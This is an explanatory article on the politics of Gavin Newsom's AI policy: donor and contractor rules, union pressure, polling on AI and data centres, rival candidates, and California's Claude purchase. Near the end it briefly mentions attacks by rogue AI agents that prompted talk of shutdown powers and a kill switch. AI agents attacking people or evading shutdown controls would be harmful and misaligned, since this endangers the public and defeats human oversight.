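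Newsom has worked hard to stay in touch with the industry's leaders. He sent about 100 chief executives cheap prepaid phones with his number in them, according to a Politico report described in Gizmodo's *Gavin Newsom Is Reportedly Sending Burner Phones to Tech CEOs*. A governor would want to hear from big employers that might move to Texas, even if he had no plans to ask them for donations.

Newsom's most valuable service to rich executives is his opposition to a proposed wealth tax, which has little to do with AI. CalMatters (2025) reported that he was "vehemently opposing" the proposal, a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. It would have cost a founder worth $10 billion about $500 million. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, and the company would pay it. His position on the tax would please donors, but he could also hold it because he fears that the people who pay much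 of California's income tax would leave.

### Which rules limit gifts from state contractors

California has no general ban on contributions to a governor from companies that sell to the state. Its main law on the subject, the Levine Act, bars many officials from accepting more than $500 from a company while they are deciding on its contract or permit and for 12 months afterwards. But the act does not cover the governor's office, and it exempts competitively bid contracts.

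A separate rule caps personal gifts to state officials at $630 a year from any one source in 2025 and 2026, but campaign contributions don't count as gifts. The half-price offer doesn't count either, because it benefits the departments rather than Newsom.

A governor can also ask a company to give to a charity or a public programme. California sets no limit on these "behested payments", but the governor must disclose them once they reach $5,000. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, donors including Facebook and Google gave about $226 million at Newsom's request. Such payments are probably the easiest legal way for a company to spend a large sum to please a governor.

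Federal law bars corporations from giving directly to presidential candidates, so Anthropic could not donate to Newsom's campaign even if it sold nothing to California. Companies may fund super PACs, committees that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with the candidate. Federal law bars companies with federal contracts from doing so, but that ban does not cover companies that contract only with states, so a contract with CDT would not trigger it.

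A company's employees can still give their own money. In the 2025–26 election cycle, a person could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, and the limit rises with inflation every two years. Many Anthropic employees could afford to give the maximum after the company's stock market flotation. If 500 employees of one company each gave $3,500 to Newsom's primary campaign, he would receive $1.75 million.

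A federal securities rule restricts donations from investment firms' executives to a sitting governor, even when he is running for president. If they give more than a small sum to an official who influences the hiring of such firms, their firm can lose two years of fees from the state's pension funds. No equivalent rule exists for software contractors. Even if California adopted one now, it might not cover Newsom's campaign, because he would no longer be an official with any say over the contract by the time most of the donations arrived.

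### The offer to technology executives

On 2 December, Politico reported that Newsom was willing to talk to technology executives who had backed President Trump and wanted to regain Democrats' favor. *Newsom Offers Big Tech CEOs a Way Back to Democrats* (Political Wire, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he said, "I'm for addition, not subtraction." He may have been thinking of people like Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who suggested in 2025 that Trump send the National Guard to San Francisco, then withdrew the suggestion.

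The progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *‘Newsom 2028 Is Now Open for Business!’* (2026) that Newsom might also give AI leaders a role in shaping regulations. The headline, a jibe taken from the critics' response, accuses him of offering influence in return for donations. His quoted words don't go that far, since he didn't promise any policy or name a price.

Consulting AI companies would be little change for Newsom. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the auditing bills he signed in September, and any government that regulates a new technology has to talk to the people who build it. The critics would have a stronger case if he gave the companies a say that he denied to unions or independent researchers.

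Still, the remarks came about a month before he was due to decide whether to run, and the audience could afford to finance a campaign. They also added to an older complaint on the left. A year earlier, Jeet Heer of The Nation had argued that Democratic voters wanted the party to get tough on AI while its leaders were "following the money instead" (Common Dreams, 2025). Heer thought this was bad policy and also bad politics, because the backlash against AI could help Democrats win back working-class voters.

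### The unions' February warning

Unions have made their demands of Newsom more openly than any donor has. In February 2026 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, joined the California Labor Federation and union leaders from several states in pressing him to sign eight AI bills. They told him his decisions would affect their support for any presidential run. He had vetoed SB 7, the first No Robo Bosses Act, four months earlier.

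Because leaders from other states took part, this was a warning about a national campaign. Unions can give a Democratic candidate money, volunteers and endorsements in early primary states, where a Californian may have little support.

By the evening of 30 September, Newsom had signed some of the eight bills. The unions had announced their condition before he acted, which is better evidence of electoral pressure than most of the other evidence about his AI policy. But the bills had also changed. SB 947, which replaced SB 7, greatly narrowed the notice requirement he had objected to. He might have signed it even without the unions' warning, and the unions might have accepted the narrower version because they preferred a law to another veto.

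Johnson reported that Newsom also did not sign several bills on the unions' list, including two that would have protected health care workers. If he cared only about endorsements, he would probably have signed every bill on the list, unless he thought signing some would be enough.

The unions' reaction was favourable, with some implied criticism. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California federation, praised the four workplace laws. Another speaker quoted by Johnson was glad that Newsom was "catching up with the overwhelming sentiment of the American people", implying that he had been late. No union could have endorsed him for president yet, because he was not a candidate.

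Pleasing the unions hurt Newsom's standing with AI companies less than is often assumed. The four laws bind employers, so OpenAI and Anthropic had little reason to fight them. He will face a harder choice if unions demand measures that developers would have to pay for, such as a charge on AI companies' revenue to support displaced workers.

### What voters told pollsters

Americans across party lines are worried about AI. In an NBC News survey of more than 7,000 adults, published in September and summarised in KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026), 70% were more worried than excited about AI, and 81% said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. A majority (56%) also thought a school that prohibited AI would prepare students for the future better than one that integrated it.

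The NBC News story from May cites a YouGov/Economist poll on the pace of AI development. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a September survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, that asked about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models.

| Response | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worried than excited about AI (NBC, September) | 70% | 77% | 64% |
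| AI development is moving too fast (YouGov/Economist, May) | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| Would not support a data centre in their community (Navigator, September) | 58% | 63% | 53% |

Democrats, whose votes Newsom would need to win the primary, are somewhat more worried about AI than Republicans are on every question. But the gaps are small by the standards of American politics, so a candidate who took a tough line on AI in the primary would not have to drop it for the general election.

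Worrying about AI does not necessarily decide how people vote. Boudreau reported that only 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living and 44% named jobs and the economy. Some of those people may be thinking partly of AI when they name jobs or electricity bills. Even so, a candidate who talked mainly about frontier models would not be addressing most voters' priorities.

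Voters seem to react more strongly to data centres than to AI itself. In a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% supported one. Among Democrats, 80% were opposed and 4% in favour. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters in the network's midterm exit polls opposed building data centres in their own communities. Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the year, according to an AP-NORC survey covered in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

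At the May conference, Newsom said the question of who pays for data centres' electricity was "a legit issue" but not the main one, because the whole system had to be "reimagined". Many voters probably consider it the main issue, since the most common worry about data centres in the Navigator survey was that they would use too much energy and raise utility costs. Newsom moved some way towards those voters by the end of September, when he signed several measures to limit data centres' costs to other customers and their harm to the environment.

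Voters' reaction to the Claude agreement is hard to predict, because most polling asks about AI in general or data centres near people's homes, not state licences for office software. The same Navigator survey found that 55% of Americans use AI tools at least once a week, while 51% view AI unfavourably. Many people evidently use AI and want the government to restrain it, which is roughly what California is doing. An opponent could still run an effective advertisement attacking Newsom for buying AI for state offices while counting the jobs it might destroy.

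### How his rivals have positioned themselves

Harris called in September for a slowdown in the development of advanced AI. Her position is simpler than Newsom's, and she does not run a state government whose purchases or tax receipts could embarrass her. Newsom has not gone as far, although his expert panel recommended letting California cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. Such a cap would slow one important part of development.

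J.B. Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, is a closer comparison because he also has a record to defend. On the day Newsom issued his September safety order, Pritzker was promoting his state's AI law and mocking Trump's claim that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Illinois has mandated outside audits of large developers and California has not, so Pritzker can say he enacted the stricter law. Newsom can reply that his November plan would go further, but the legislature would have to pass it after he leaves office. In February, Pritzker also proposed a two-year pause in tax incentives for data centres.

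Two other possible candidates have focused on data centres. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a congresswoman from New York, wants a moratorium on building them. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, offers faster permits to companies that pay for their own power, protect workers and limit environmental damage. Ocasio-Cortez's position is closer to the views Democrats express in polls. Shapiro's approach is more like that of Newsom, who tends to accept the industry and attach conditions.

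Harris can attack AI companies in general terms, but this is harder for Newsom because the industry is based in his state and he has spent years claiming credit for its success. In June 2025, his office boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies (Governor of California (2025)). In *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI*, a Bloomberg column published the day after his May order on jobs, Smith (2026) noted that his usual boast about California "writing the rules of the future" sounded worse once those rules had begun to upend people's livelihoods.

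### Explaining the mixed record

The NBC story and Smith's column both suggest that Newsom moved towards the industry's critics because he wants to be president. NBC pointed to his May order, his plan to spend more on antitrust enforcement, and his hiring of Rohit Chopra, who has warned about AI and once headed the federal consumer finance regulator. Newsom had also been courting Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's loudest critics of AI's economic effects.

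But Newsom was alarmed about AI years before the 2028 campaign. In an interview during his first year as governor, reported in Axios' *California's governor warns Big Tech could be "steamrolled"* (2019), he argued that technology was disrupting jobs more than globalisation was, and that this would get "exponentially worse". He also favoured a "data dividend", which technology companies would pay to Californians for using their data. In his May 2026 order he requested ways to direct some AI revenue to public purposes, which looks like a later version of that idea. Ambitious politicians do plan far ahead, but the 2019 interview makes it hard to argue that he invented his concern about jobs for the campaign.

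Newsom's own explanation is that using AI and guarding against it belong together. When he promoted a new council on technology in December 2025, he said that California would "capture the benefits, mitigate the harms" (Governor of California (2025)). This would explain a procurement order that both sped up purchases and asked for safeguards. It would also explain almost anything else he might do, since every decision about AI either uses it or guards against it. The explanation is tested only when one aim advances without the other. This happened in the summer of 2026, when the state agreed to buy Claude on schedule while the vendor certifications disappeared from public view.

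The state's existing work on AI explains the purchase better than Newsom's expected presidential run does. Under Newsom's 2023 order on AI, state departments wrote purchasing guidelines and ran pilot projects, which led to the competition that Anthropic won. The programme was nearly three years old when Newsom announced the agreement as its next step. Many of the officials involved would have done the same work under a governor with no plans to run for another office.

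| Decision | Explanation it fits best | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Protecting the industry, whether from conviction or for donors | He signed SB 53 a year later |
| March 2026 procurement order | Adoption and safeguards together | No good evidence that he adopted the certifications |
| Claude agreement, June 2026 | The programme that began in 2023 | He announced it personally, as a first of its kind |
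| No Robo Bosses Act, September 2026 | Union pressure before a campaign | Legislators had narrowed the bill he vetoed |
| Safety order and report, autumn 2026 | A campaign, or alarm about rogue agents | Both were under way in the same weeks |

The last row is the most important because Newsom vetoed a kill switch in 2024 and was promoting one two years later. In May, his former deputy chief of staff, Jason Elliott, had defended such changes, telling NBC that AI was moving faster than any issue he had seen, so officials' positions "naturally should be evolving". Elliott is hardly neutral, but the attacks by AI agents that summer gave his argument more weight. Even a governor with no interest in the presidency might have changed his mind about shutdown powers after those attacks.

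The timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Newsom issued his safety order on 18 September, in the same week that Harris called for a slowdown and on the same day that Pritzker was promoting his law. He was also responding to the attacks, and he had less than four months left in office. The rush of bill signings that month would have happened in any year, because the legislature sends the governor most of its bills at the end of August and he must decide on them by 30 September.

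Newsom's motive would be fairly plain if he had signed a bill that his advisers had told him was bad policy. A campaign may provide a more public test, because rivals will press him to say whether the federal government should be able to shut down a model made by a company whose employees are paying for his advertisements.
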